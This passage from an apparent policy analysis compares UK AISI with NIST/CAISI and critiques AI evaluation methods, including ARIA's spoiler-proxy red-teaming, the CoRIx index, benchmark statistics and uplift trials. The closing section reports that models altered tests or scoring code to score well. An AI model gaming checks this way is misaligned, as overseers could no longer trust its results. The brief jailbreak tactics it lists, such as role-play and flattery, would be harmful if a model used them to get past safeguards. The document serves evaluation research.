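NIST's full $56 million in AI spending is not a fair comparison for UK AISI's budget, because much of it pays for ordinary measurement work. In Britain such work, so far as it exists, would come under the National Measurement System. The two countries also divide their money differently. UK AISI's budget equals 46% of what Britain spends on its general measurement system, while CAISI's maximum funding is a little over 1% of the funding for NIST's laboratory programs.

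The largest uncertainty is on the American side, because CAISI's budget leaves out testing by the Energy Department and the NSA. If this hidden spending came to $70 million a year, the two countries would spend the same amount in dollars. Britain's intelligence services have hidden spending too, so it is hard to know which way a full accounting would move the ratio.

The British lead grew in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million ($160 million) for UK AISI without specifying over how many years. If spread over the three years from April 2027, the money would raise the annual budget to £100 million ($133 million). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions a larger figure of £500 million alongside frontier testing, but that sum also covers cyber defenses and the protection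 of schools, hospitals and councils.

### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Startups Magazine reported closer ties with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Critics saw this as a sign that Britain was following Washington, and feared that an institute tied to security agencies would stop working on risks that don't involve a human adversary.

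That fear has mostly proved unfounded. RepliBench, the sandbagging game, the sabotage tests and The Alignment Project all came after the change. Although people who cared about bias did lose something, the change took very little away from those who worry about catastrophe. The British government has also become more willing to use the phrase "loss of control." In October it said it would consider protections against AI systems that evade human oversight, as part of a cyber security bill.

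### Ties with companies and the growth agenda

UK AISI has formal partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government also wants investment from these companies. The October announcement that gave the institute £120 million also promised to "scale up home grown AI firms." It included a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models, at prices the companies set.

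People also move between government and the AI companies. Onwurah's letter objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA is separate from UK AISI, but few people know enough to run either, and most of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies.

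The best reply is what the institute tells ministers. On November 30 its directors published a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. An AI company probably would not have wanted to publish that. A cynic might answer that alarming letters help an institute get funding, and that this one did not require companies to do anything.

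The growth agenda may do more harm by adding work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to "anchor" a British industry of AI assurance firms, which test and certify other companies' systems, though they admit this would go beyond its remit as a security research body. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The Treasury expects some of the new £120 million to pay for technical standards, and Burnham has promised that the institute will publish details of international standards before the next G20 meeting. Some of this may be worth doing, but standards and help for domestic industry are the tasks that dilute risk testing at NIST. A few more years of such requests could make UK AISI a lot like NIST, which it is supposed to improve on.

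### Has a test ever changed a release?

UK AISI's tests have changed products. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI described fixing flaws that the British institute had reported. DSIT's claim that dozens of vulnerabilities were found before release also supports this.

There seems to be no public case of a company canceling or postponing a model because of the UK institute's test results. In September 2026, two leading companies released new models while the institute was shut out, which strongly suggests that its approval was not a condition of release. A company might have delayed a launch by a week to fix something the testers found without outsiders knowing, since neither side has much reason to disclose it.

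Supporters can say that a measurement body's job is to inform people who have power, not to stop releases, and British ministers do appear to listen. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) describes how ministers wrote an open letter urging businesses to improve their cyber security after the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. Burnham used the November letter to argue for an international agreement. This is influence on government policy, but whether it lowers the risk depends on what governments can make companies do, and at present they can't make them do much.

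### The institute or the money

Even if UK AISI does better work than CAISSI on catastrophic risk, the reason may not be that it is a separate institute. It also has eight times the budget, and CAISSI might have built RepliBench with $80 million a year. UK AISI can also pay researchers more than ordinary civil servants, and successive prime ministers took an interest in it.

The American center's history is a problem for both explanations. It also began as a dedicated safety institute, in the same month as UK AISI, and its funding and mandate then changed with the administration. UK AISI kept most of its program through changes of government, but no law protects it, and a minister could redirect it with a press release, much as the Commerce Department redirected the American center.

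Supporters of a separate institute can partly answer this objection by pointing to the risks CAISI is told to test for. More money would let the center run more tests, but its mandate would still not direct it to look for sandbagging or sabotage in American models. If Congress grants the funding increase and the center's list of risks doesn't change, the case for a separate institute will be considerably stronger.

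## Do NIST's generative AI programs measure anything dangerous?

Whether NIST's AI money mainly serves industry depends partly on what ITL's evaluations of generative AI measure. On the published evidence, they do not measure dangerous capabilities, and the test that comes closest to doing so is about television. The evaluations measure things such as whether a chatbot is helpful and follows its instructions, or whether software can tell machine writing from human writing.

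### Spoilers, hamburgers and a trip to Baltimore

ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, is ITL's attempt to study what happens when people use an AI system. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that such study needs its own methods, because a system can do its job well and still cause harm. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, all chatbots that developers had adapted to one or more of three scenarios.

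In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, allergies and other preferences, and in Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice. Each scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the chatbot should tell the user and what it should withhold, and each stood in for a more serious risk. NIST (2025) told testers that spoilers represented private, proprietary and "dangerous information," meal planning represented risks of personalization such as harmful bias, and travel represented confident falsehoods.

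NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used only a few fixed prompts: three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In the television script, the user asks for no spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22 of *Friends*, then asks about Chandler's and Monica's love interests. Those two characters get together just after that episode, so a good chatbot would name only their earlier partners. The meal script has eight questions about a July 4th cookout, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and "the more raw, the better."

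At the red-teaming level, people tried to break the chatbot's guardrails. The June 2024 draft of *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues) suggested tactics such as role-playing, flattery, reverse psychology and telling the chatbot to repeat itself endlessly. Afterwards the attackers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took.

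In field testing, ordinary users asked the chatbots about a show, meal or trip of their choosing. They rated the answers, reported whether the chatbot had broken its rule, and said how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on ARIA's scoring method, the pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. In the August 2024 version of the plan, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) said the pilot's field testers would be federal government volunteers. They expected the full program to have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers, and they scheduled its first full evaluation for spring 2025. NIST published the report on the pilot in November 2025.

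### What the annotators decided

Seven trained annotators read the 508 conversations and recorded 1,582 sets of judgments. Four of the annotators assessed risk, including whether the chatbot had violated its guardrail. Pairs of annotators judged other qualities, such as how useful the answers were and how natural the dialogue was.

The guardrail question proved hard to answer. NIST reports the answers before and after "calibration," in which annotators usually compare their judgments and agree on how to interpret the question.

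| Did the application violate its guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Annotator did not reach the question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Before calibration, annotators who reached the question could not answer it 15% of the time. When they did answer, they found a violation in 29% of cases, compared with 18% after calibration. These figures are based on counts of individual answers, so they do not show how often two annotators disagreed about the same conversation. An agreement rate would be more informative, and NIST has the data to calculate one because it collected nearly two judgments per conversation on average. The drop from 29% to 18% does not establish that calibration made the annotators more lenient, because the second set is much smaller and may cover different conversations.

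Still, the annotators were judging television plots and recipes, which most adults understand. If trained people often cannot tell whether a chatbot revealed an ending, it will be harder to tell whether one revealed a useful step in making a pathogen, and few people are qualified to make that judgment.

NIST's definition of a guardrail violation adds to the difficulty because it covers both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content, and red teamers could aim for either. The definition makes sense for a product such as a television guide, which doesn't work if it refuses to discuss television. For weapons, the two errors have very different consequences, yet explaining how to make a nerve agent and refusing to explain how soap works would each count as one violation.

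### How the index works

NIST combines the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. The index runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. In the pilot, it covered only "validity and reliability," roughly whether an application dependably does what its users need.

The calculation uses what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree, in which the individual answers are at the bottom and each higher level summarizes the one below it. NIST published example scores for three applications, and the travel planner's scores are enough to check the arithmetic.

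In model testing, the annotators' five items scored 0, 0, 3.00, 0 and 0.62, which average 0.72. For red teaming, the annotators' labels averaged 3.52 and the testers' own answers 2.24, so the level scores

(3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88.

For field testing, the two figures are 3.06 and 1.67, which average 2.36. The index is the worst of the three levels:

max(0.72, 2.88, 2.36) = 2.88.

This matches the rule that Greenberg and colleagues give, except that NIST summarizes the field testers' questionnaires with the median (the middle value) instead of the mean.

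The table gives the scores for all three applications, along with two of the items at the bottom of the tree. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task.

| | Travel planner | Spoiler guard | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Index** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
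| *Guardrail violations under attack, by annotators* | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| *Guardrail failures that field testers noticed* | 3.33 | 0.0 | 3.33 |

### What the index can hide

Taking the maximum at the top makes sense for a risk score, because good behavior with ordinary users should not cancel out bad behavior under attack. The problem is that NIST averages unlike things lower down.

The spoiler guard's risk index of 4.29, which comes from field testing, largely reflects people's disappointment with the chatbot. It is the average of the annotators' score of 3.58 and the field testers' median of 5.00. The testers found the application unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, and each of those items scored 5.00. But the item asking whether it had revealed spoilers scored 0.0, the lowest possible risk.

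The annotators' score for guardrail violations under attack was 5.40, the highest of all their red-teaming items for this application. This figure is the closest to the danger that spoilers are supposed to represent, but it has no effect on the index. NIST averages it with eight other items, averages the result with the red teamers' own answers, and then discards the red-teaming score because the field-testing score is higher. If NIST had used the mean for the field testers' questionnaires, field testing would have scored about 3.46, and the index would have been the red-teaming score of 3.55.

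Suppose NIST used the travel planner's tree for a chatbot meant to withhold real weapons information. The guardrail fails every time at every level, but the chatbot is otherwise perfect. The annotators' guardrail item scores 10 under attack, but it is one of eight, so their average is 1.25. The red teamers report that all their attacks worked (10) and that the answers were relevant (0), for an average of 5. Red teaming therefore scores about 3.1. Model testing scores 2.0 and field testing 0.7, since the median ignores the one questionnaire item on which the chatbot failed. The chatbot gives weapons instructions to everyone who asks, yet its index is 3.1 out of 10, not far above the 2.88 that Greenberg and colleagues describe as a low risk.

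NIST did not design the pilot index for that use. Its researchers, Greenberg and colleagues, say that the scores do not yet account for uncertainty, should not be used to rank models, and have yet to be formally validated. They also note that the meal planner's score of 6.30 is based on small samples. Field testers were much happier with the planner than annotators were, perhaps because the testers missed mistakes or because the fixed prompts were unlike real requests.

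NIST publishes the branches of the tree along with the score, so anyone can find these problems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. A reader who looks only at the top of the tree will still get a single number. A version for weapons would need a separate branch for the guardrail, so that no other result could dilute it.

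### Can a spoiler stand in for a nerve agent?

NIST became less specific over time about what the spoilers represented. In the June 2024 draft, Schwartz and colleagues described the risk as easier access to harmful information "such as dangerous biological materials." By August the example had become "dangerous materials," listed after private data and intellectual property. The instructions in the pilot report mention only "dangerous information."

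The practical reason for using a stand-in is that NIST does not want to run open tests with people's private data, let alone with pathogen recipes. Schwartz and colleagues propose removing the "what" of a risk and keeping the "how," which here is the way people try to get information out of a chatbot. They say that tools built from "validated proxies" can then be applied to similar real-world situations.

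Some of what these tests show about how people get past guardrails probably applies to dangerous subjects too. Role-playing is a common way to attack any guardrail, and a chatbot that reveals a plot twist after two minutes of flattery has a weakness its developer should worry about. A harmless subject also lets NIST recruit dozens of attackers without security clearances. Television is a good subject for working out how many testers to hire, how to record a long conversation or how to write the annotators' instructions.

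A spoiler score is much weaker evidence about whether a particular model would help with a weapon, partly because the two kinds of guardrails are built differently. ARIA's participants tuned their applications to the scenario, which a developer could do with little more than a paragraph of instructions. The large AI companies train their models to refuse requests about weapons and often add separate systems that monitor the conversation. A model could pass a weapons test and fail the spoiler test simply because its developer put far more work into the weapons guardrails.

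The information is also different. Almost any model trained on internet text can describe how *Friends* ends, so a test of a spoiler guardrail measures, at most, how well an application withholds information. With a nerve agent, the danger also depends on whether the model's advice is correct and whether the user could follow it. A spoiler test measures neither, so it cannot measure a dangerous capability.

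Spoilers are also fairly easy to identify, because they come after a certain episode. Chemistry has no such cutoff between safe and dangerous facts, as DualChem's ambiguous questions show, and an attacker can ask for a procedure in twenty pieces that each look innocent. Persistence also matters, and a volunteer with a television quiz is unlikely to try as hard as UK AISI's experts, who have spent hours on a single jailbreak.

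NIST could test how much these differences matter using perhaps 20 models with their normal safeguards in place. One group of testers would attack each model's spoiler guardrail. A second group, working in a secure setting, would use the same tactics for the same amount of time to seek help with weapons. If the models that revealed the most spoilers also revealed the most weapons information, that would be some evidence that the spoiler test can stand in for a weapons test. However, newer models might do better on both tests for unrelated reasons, so the pattern would also have to hold among models of similar age and ability.

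NIST would have stronger evidence if it used the spoiler results to forecast how the next five models would do on the weapons test, and recorded the forecast before running the test. It could also check whether fixing a weakness revealed by the spoiler test strengthens a model's weapons guardrail. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow this kind of testing, and NIST could publish the correlation between the two tests' results while keeping the weapons questions secret.

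Neither the pilot report nor the paper on the index includes such a comparison. Until someone makes one, the fair reading is that ARIA has tested a way of running evaluations and that its spoiler scores measure only how AI systems handle spoilers.

### Machine writers against machine detectors

NIST GenAI is a contest in which teams called generators build systems that write like people, and teams called detectors build systems that try to detect the machine-written text. Both sides can improve between rounds. The format comes from ITL's older shared-task evaluations, such as TREC, which compares search systems.

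*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo et al., 2025) describes the first contest, which began in April 2024. NIST gave the generators a topic and about 25 news articles, and asked for a summary of no more than 250 words. It mixed these summaries with ones written by people and asked the detectors to score each one from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Although 172 organizations and individuals from 13 countries registered, only six generator teams and eleven detector teams, from 14 organizations, took part.

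The main measure of a detector is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine summary higher than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If the AUC is below 0.5, the detector rates the generator's summaries as more human than the human-written ones more often than not.

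AUC measures only the ranking, so NIST added Brier scores, which measure how far the detector's scores are from the truth. For n machine summaries with detection scores p, the Brier score is

BrierT = (1/n) Σ (1 − p)²,

and for human summaries it is the average of p². Suppose a detector gives every machine summary 0.2 and every human summary 0.1. The ranking is flawless and the AUC is 1, but BrierT is 0.64. Anyone who treated 0.5 as the dividing line would conclude that people had written everything.

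The results varied widely. In the first round, one team's best entry against GPT-4 had an AUC of 1.000 and a BrierT of 0.000. Another entry from the same team had an AUC of 0.48 against the older GPT-3.5 and rated every machine summary as almost certainly human. In the third round, which used 1,683 summaries, several detectors separated particular generators from people perfectly, but one pairing had an AUC of 0.0083, so the detector ranked human and machine summaries in the wrong order more than 99% of the time. Iyer and colleagues conclude that some generators could deceive most detectors and that some detectors could catch almost all generators.

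They also conclude that detectors generally improved from round to round. This is less certain because each round used a different set of summaries, and five of the eleven detector teams had left by the third. A single team supplied 92 of the 161 entries in that round, so the change may partly reflect which teams were still taking part.

The contest measured whether generated text could pass as human writing. A propagandist would want that ability, and Iyer and colleagues mention national security as a reason to study it. But the task was to summarize the news, and NIST took no position on whether the text was true. The baseline models are also long out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to how well detectors would do against the models of late 2026.

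### Measuring belief

The new text round is more ambitious. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* adds a third kind of participant, the prompter, who tries to get an AI system to write either accurate, credible stories or "intentionally misleading yet believable" ones. Detectors must now also predict what proportion of readers will believe a text. According to the program's schedule, NIST opened registration in March 2026 and planned a dry run for September and the launch for October.

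This is the closest ITL's generative AI work comes to measuring a harmful ability, because a high score for a misleading story would mean that people believed something false. Writing such stories is not a dangerous capability in the sense of mass harm, although a false story about an epidemic or an election could do a lot of damage. The test would measure uplift only if NIST also found out how many readers believe misleading stories that people write without AI. That comparison would be fairly cheap to add and would make the result much more useful to a government.

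The other rounds are about defenses. NIST scheduled an image contest for October 2026 in which teams embed and detect watermarks, hidden marks that identify a picture as AI-generated. Contests on generating and detecting images and audio are to follow. NIST also has a separate deepfake evaluation for forensic use, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, which the AI Action Plan proposed as the basis for a voluntary benchmark. A court could use such a benchmark to decide how far to trust software that classifies a recording as genuine. A fake recording could convict someone, but the benchmark would measure the detection software, not what a frontier model can do.

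### Instructions for other people's tests

In late summer 2026, NIST released two publications with methods for organizations that want to run their own evaluations. The TEVV-Athlon draft, open for comment until October 6, describes a four-stage procedure for designing an assessment around an organization's goals. The AI system goes through "Events" and "Tools," which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever the organization wants to measure. NIST says the framework should suit everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which followed in September, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

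Neither document is itself a measurement, so whether they are used to measure anything dangerous depends on who adopts them. A bank could design a TEVV-Athlon for its customer-service chatbot, and a weapons laboratory could in principle design one for chemical misuse. The bank is the more likely user, because NIST presents the framework as a way to "build trust and encourage adoption," and a weapons laboratory already has specialists who know what they want to test. Anyone who does adapt ARIA to a serious risk would benefit most from advice about the problems in the pilot, especially how to keep an average from hiding the one answer that matters.

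### Blind tests for quantum science, genomics and public safety

The newest program, AITE, has the most conventional design and perhaps the most potential for testing for danger. In a road map dated July 24, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute a task and a data set that nobody else can obtain, and learn how the top models perform. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others.

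The first three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, all involve analyzing images, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Reading an image correctly is an ordinary scientific skill, so a high score on the genomics task would not show that a model could help someone alter a virus.

Results are scarce so far. NIST launched the program with results from one model, which the road map does not name, and the evaluation period began in August. NIST plans a public leaderboard that will list each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty, which the ARIA pilot lacked. It hopes to eventually have hundreds of combinations of task, data set and field.

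AITE's design does not limit it to harmless subjects. A biosecurity group could offer NIST a private set of laboratory problems, and NIST intends to make the system secure enough for controlled government information, though not for classified material. With a neutral tester, secret questions and a growing queue of models, AITE has much of what a dangerous-capability test needs.

NIST will choose the early data sets by how easy they are to add and how much impact they are likely to have, and developers volunteer their models. A company that would gladly compete on quantum science has little reason to enter a contest that ranks models by how useful they are to a poisoner. NIST would have to keep the results of such a contest off the public leaderboard and find a way to get reluctant developers to take part, and the road map provides for neither.

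## Do methods for ordinary benchmarks work for dangerous capabilities and propensities?

NIST could in principle replace AITE's quantum images with virology problems. How well that would test for danger depends on how many benchmarking methods still work when the subject changes. The case for treating commercial measurement as preparation for risk testing requires most of them to work. The statistics and record-keeping carry over almost intact, but benchmarking is much less useful for measuring what a novice could do with a model's help, or what a model would do if its input suggested that nobody was monitoring it.

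### Four NIST documents

Four NIST documents deal with these methods, and only one of them is both finished and official.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | How developers should manage the risk of deliberate misuse | Second draft, January 2025; no sign of a final version |
| AI 800-2 | How to run automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026; comments closed March 31 |
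| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark scores | Published February 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | How to measure uplift | First draft, November 24, 2026; comments open until February 22, 2027 |

The center drafted AI 800-1, the oldest of the documents, under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), a broadly favorable comment on the first version. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) describes its subject as the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. The second draft came out five days before the change of administration. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the draft's fuller guidance for companies other than the original developer. In March 2026 NIST showed its advisory committee a list of the center's evaluation guidelines, which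 included 800-2, 800-3 and a document on monitoring models after release, but not 800-1.

NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, use or test models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. In July, testers from ten governments built on it in *Best Practice* (2026), a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* still cited the first draft of AI 800-2.

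The network says its guide does not cover several kinds of test, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need a specialist's judgment, propensity tests and uplift studies. It chose this scope to help new testers get started, and it says many of the guide's practices also suit agents. Still, the excluded tests include nearly every kind of test, other than question sets, that CAISI or UK AISI would use to look for a catastrophic capability.

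### From a worry to a list of tasks

The network tells evaluators to write a precise definition of what they will measure before testing, state what it leaves out, and explain why the chosen tasks fit it. This advice works equally well for testing whether a model can help write code and whether it can help make a nerve agent.

Checking the definition against reality is easier for products. A company that buys a coding model because of its benchmark score will find out within months whether its programmers fix more bugs. Evaluators cannot safely wait for a pandemic to validate a test of whether a model could help cause one. When a benchmark is only indirectly related to its purpose, the network advises gathering evidence from experts and "threat models," which describe who might attack, how, and what they lack. The test's validity then depends on how well someone has guessed the details of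 an attack that has not happened.

Omissions also have different consequences. A product benchmark that omits tax questions is less useful to accountants, but a weapons test that omits one route to a pathogen may have left out the only route that works. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) quotes an expert who pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

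The two cases are more alike when it comes to choosing individual questions. Both kinds of tester want questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model has not seen in training. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes how NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. This finding from harmless questions is useful for risk testing, because a biologist who designs a weapons test around a step that experts consider hard may be testing a step that is hard for people but not for models.

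### Getting a model to do its best

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester asked badly. "Elicitation" means drawing out what a model can do by rewording instructions, giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer.

The main danger is that a tester keeps adjusting the set-up to suit the particular questions. The network recommends splitting the benchmark into three separate groups: two to five questions for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can reserve more for the final score. But scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a tester tunes on 450 of 600 questions and scores the other 150, the standard error of a 50% score is about four points, compared with about two if all 600 were scored.

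Product and risk testers can use the same split but usually want to elicit different things. A buyer needs to know how the model typically performs with the usual settings, while a risk tester needs to know the most that a determined, well-funded group could get out of it. The risk tester therefore needs more attempts, more computing power and weaker safeguards. It is never clear when to stop, because a low score could always mean that the tester gave up too soon.

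Allowing more attempts can greatly increase the share of tasks a model completes. Suppose one model always completes the same 10% of tasks and never the rest, while another has a 10% chance at every task on each attempt. Both average 10% on a single run. If an attacker can try each task ten times and recognize success, the first model still completes 10% of the tasks, while the second completes about 65%.

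Benchmarks are less suited to measuring attacks on safeguards, because they keep their tasks fixed so that scores are comparable, while an attacker changes tactics until something works. In its March presentation, NIST warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. CAISI has built an automated system that uses an evolutionary search, which generally means keeping the attacks that work best, varying them and trying again. The system measures how much of this effort an attacker needs to exploit each model. This measure is closer to the number of hours UK AISI reports its experts needed for a jailbreak than to a percentage score on a list of questions.

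### DualChem and the limits of a question set

Scale AI's DualChem is the best public example of American benchmarking methods applied to a dangerous subject. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests rather than ambiguous ones like DualChem's. Experts selected its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. FedScoop reports that typical accuracy is about 50% and that the best models reach 67%. With 600 questions, that gap is about six times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

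Scale also compared the models' judgments of risk with their willingness to answer. Its researchers expected models to refuse when they judged the risk high and the benefit low, and to answer more often when they judged the reverse, but did not find this pattern. The models' judgments of severity also differed considerably from the experts'. So a fairly ordinary question set produced a finding about how models behave as well as what they know. This finding suggests that teaching a model to recognize dangerous chemistry would not be enough to make it refuse.

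But DualChem does not measure uplift, because no novices took part. Some novices might have found the same answers with a search engine. Others might not have known what to ask or which half of the answers was correct.

A model's accuracy on individual steps can overstate or understate the danger it poses. If a procedure had ten independent steps and a model got each one right half the time, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 67% a step, it would succeed about 2% of the time. These low rates can understate the danger because a trained chemist could catch many of the errors, and a model with poor overall accuracy could still supply the one fact that a capable group was missing. Nobody can estimate uplift from 50% accuracy without testing people.

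The network warns that automation draws testers toward whatever a machine can score. Benchmarks with open-ended answers often use a language model as the judge, and the network wants evaluators to check such judges against human judgments on a sample. A company can use its own staff to check a model that scores customer-service answers, but a government checking one that scores answers about nerve agents needs chemists it trusts with the material. ARIA avoids this need by using television spoilers as a stand-in, so it doesn't test chemistry.

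### What "plus or minus two points" means

The usual standard error for a proportion p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 50% on 600 questions, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) = 0.0204,

or about two percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 46% to 54%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full AI 800-3, distinguishes two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 600 questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been in the benchmark.

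Suppose the model always gets the same 300 questions right and the other 300 wrong. Its score would be the same on every run, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no statistical error. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of two points, because a different 600 questions might have been easier or harder. If the model instead has an even chance on every question, its score will vary from run to run, and averaging ten runs would cut the standard error of both measures to about 0.65 points. The usual formula is right for generalized accuracy from a single run but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

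AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version uses the formula with which CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with American models, and treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a normal distribution. The analyst can then estimate how much difficulty varies, and therefore how much the score might change with new questions. Keller and colleagues tested this kind of analysis on 22 models and three benchmarks. It gave similar scores to simple averaging and narrower intervals, but required more assumptions.

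The same analysis separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models tended to get the same table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more erratic from one attempt to the next on the fallacies. NIST presents this as useful background on a benchmark, but it could be the main result for a risk tester, because an attacker who can retry benefits much more from an erratic model than from one that always fails on the same steps.

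This mathematics applies equally well to dangerous questions, but one of its assumptions is harder to meet. Generalized accuracy treats the questions as a sample from some larger population. A company can get close to this by drawing 600 real emails from its customers, but no such pool of weapons projects exists, and attackers choose their questions instead of drawing them at random. When a risk tester reports "50%, plus or minus four", that margin therefore covers only the smallest part of the uncertainty.

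### Forty novices in each group

Uplift trials involve much larger statistical errors. Suppose 40 novices attempt a task with a search engine and two succeed, or 5%. Another 40 have the search engine and a model, and six succeed, or 15%. The estimated uplift is ten percentage points, which is a tripling of the success rate. Its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) = 0.066,

so the 95% interval is 10 ± 13 points, or from about −3 to +23. (The formula is only approximate with so few successes.) The trial is compatible with a model that gives no help at all and with one that gives nearly one novice in four an ability they lacked. If the true uplift were ten points, a trial of this size would detect it at the usual 5% significance level only about a third of the time.

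| Design | Result | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions, one model | 50% correct | 2.0 points | 46% to 54% |
| 40 people in each group | 10 points of uplift | 6.6 points | −3 to +23 points |
| 140 people in each group | 10 points of uplift | 3.5 points | +3 to +17 points |
| 420 people in each group | 10 points of uplift | 2.0 points | +6 to +14 points |

The last row has the same standard error as the benchmark but needs 840 people. Real trials are usually much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would still include zero.

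Each observation in a trial with people also costs far more than a benchmark answer. A model can answer 600 questions in an afternoon, and each answer is a data point. A novice who spends two days on a laboratory plan may provide only one data point, success or failure, and the researchers have to find, pay and supervise that person. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant costs $1,000 and a model's answer costs ten cents. The 600-question benchmark then costs $60 per model, while a trial with two groups of 140 people costs $280,000.

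When a new model comes out, the tester can run the benchmark again for another $60. A trial needs new participants, because the old ones have learned the task. It may also need a new control group, because the baseline will have moved. One interviewee called this moving baseline a "boiling frog" problem, because if each model is compared only with the tools people had just before it, every step can look small while the total becomes large.

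Several of the usual protections in randomized medical trials work badly in trials of AI models. A pill stays the same throughout a trial, but a model can change. An interviewee on a cybersecurity study saw the same model start refusing more requests after what seemed to be an unannounced update. People in a control group cannot easily get an experimental drug, but they can open a chatbot on their phones. Participants also know whether they have a model to use, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

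The people whose performance matters most are the hardest to recruit for a trial. A trial on legal work used law students because lawyers were too expensive. A trial on bioterrorism has to use students or professionals in place of terrorists, who would have different motives and perhaps years to practice. Adding participants would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not fix this mismatch between the participants and the people they stand in for.

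Paskov and colleagues collected partial remedies, including shared libraries of tasks, guaranteed access to a fixed version of a model, and an "amnesty" in which participants can admit afterwards that they cheated. The first two would suit a government well. One agency could pay for a task library that many researchers use, and CAISI could use its existing agreements to ask developers to keep a version available. NIST could use SP 2400-801 to turn such suggestions into common practice. That document came out ten months after the draft on benchmarks, which suggests that its method was harder to write down.

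### When agents cheat

Agents can use tools, run code and sometimes search the web, and each of these gives them new ways to score well without doing the task. Before CAISI searched its own old transcripts for cheating, the evaluator METR had seen models alter the tests or the scoring code.

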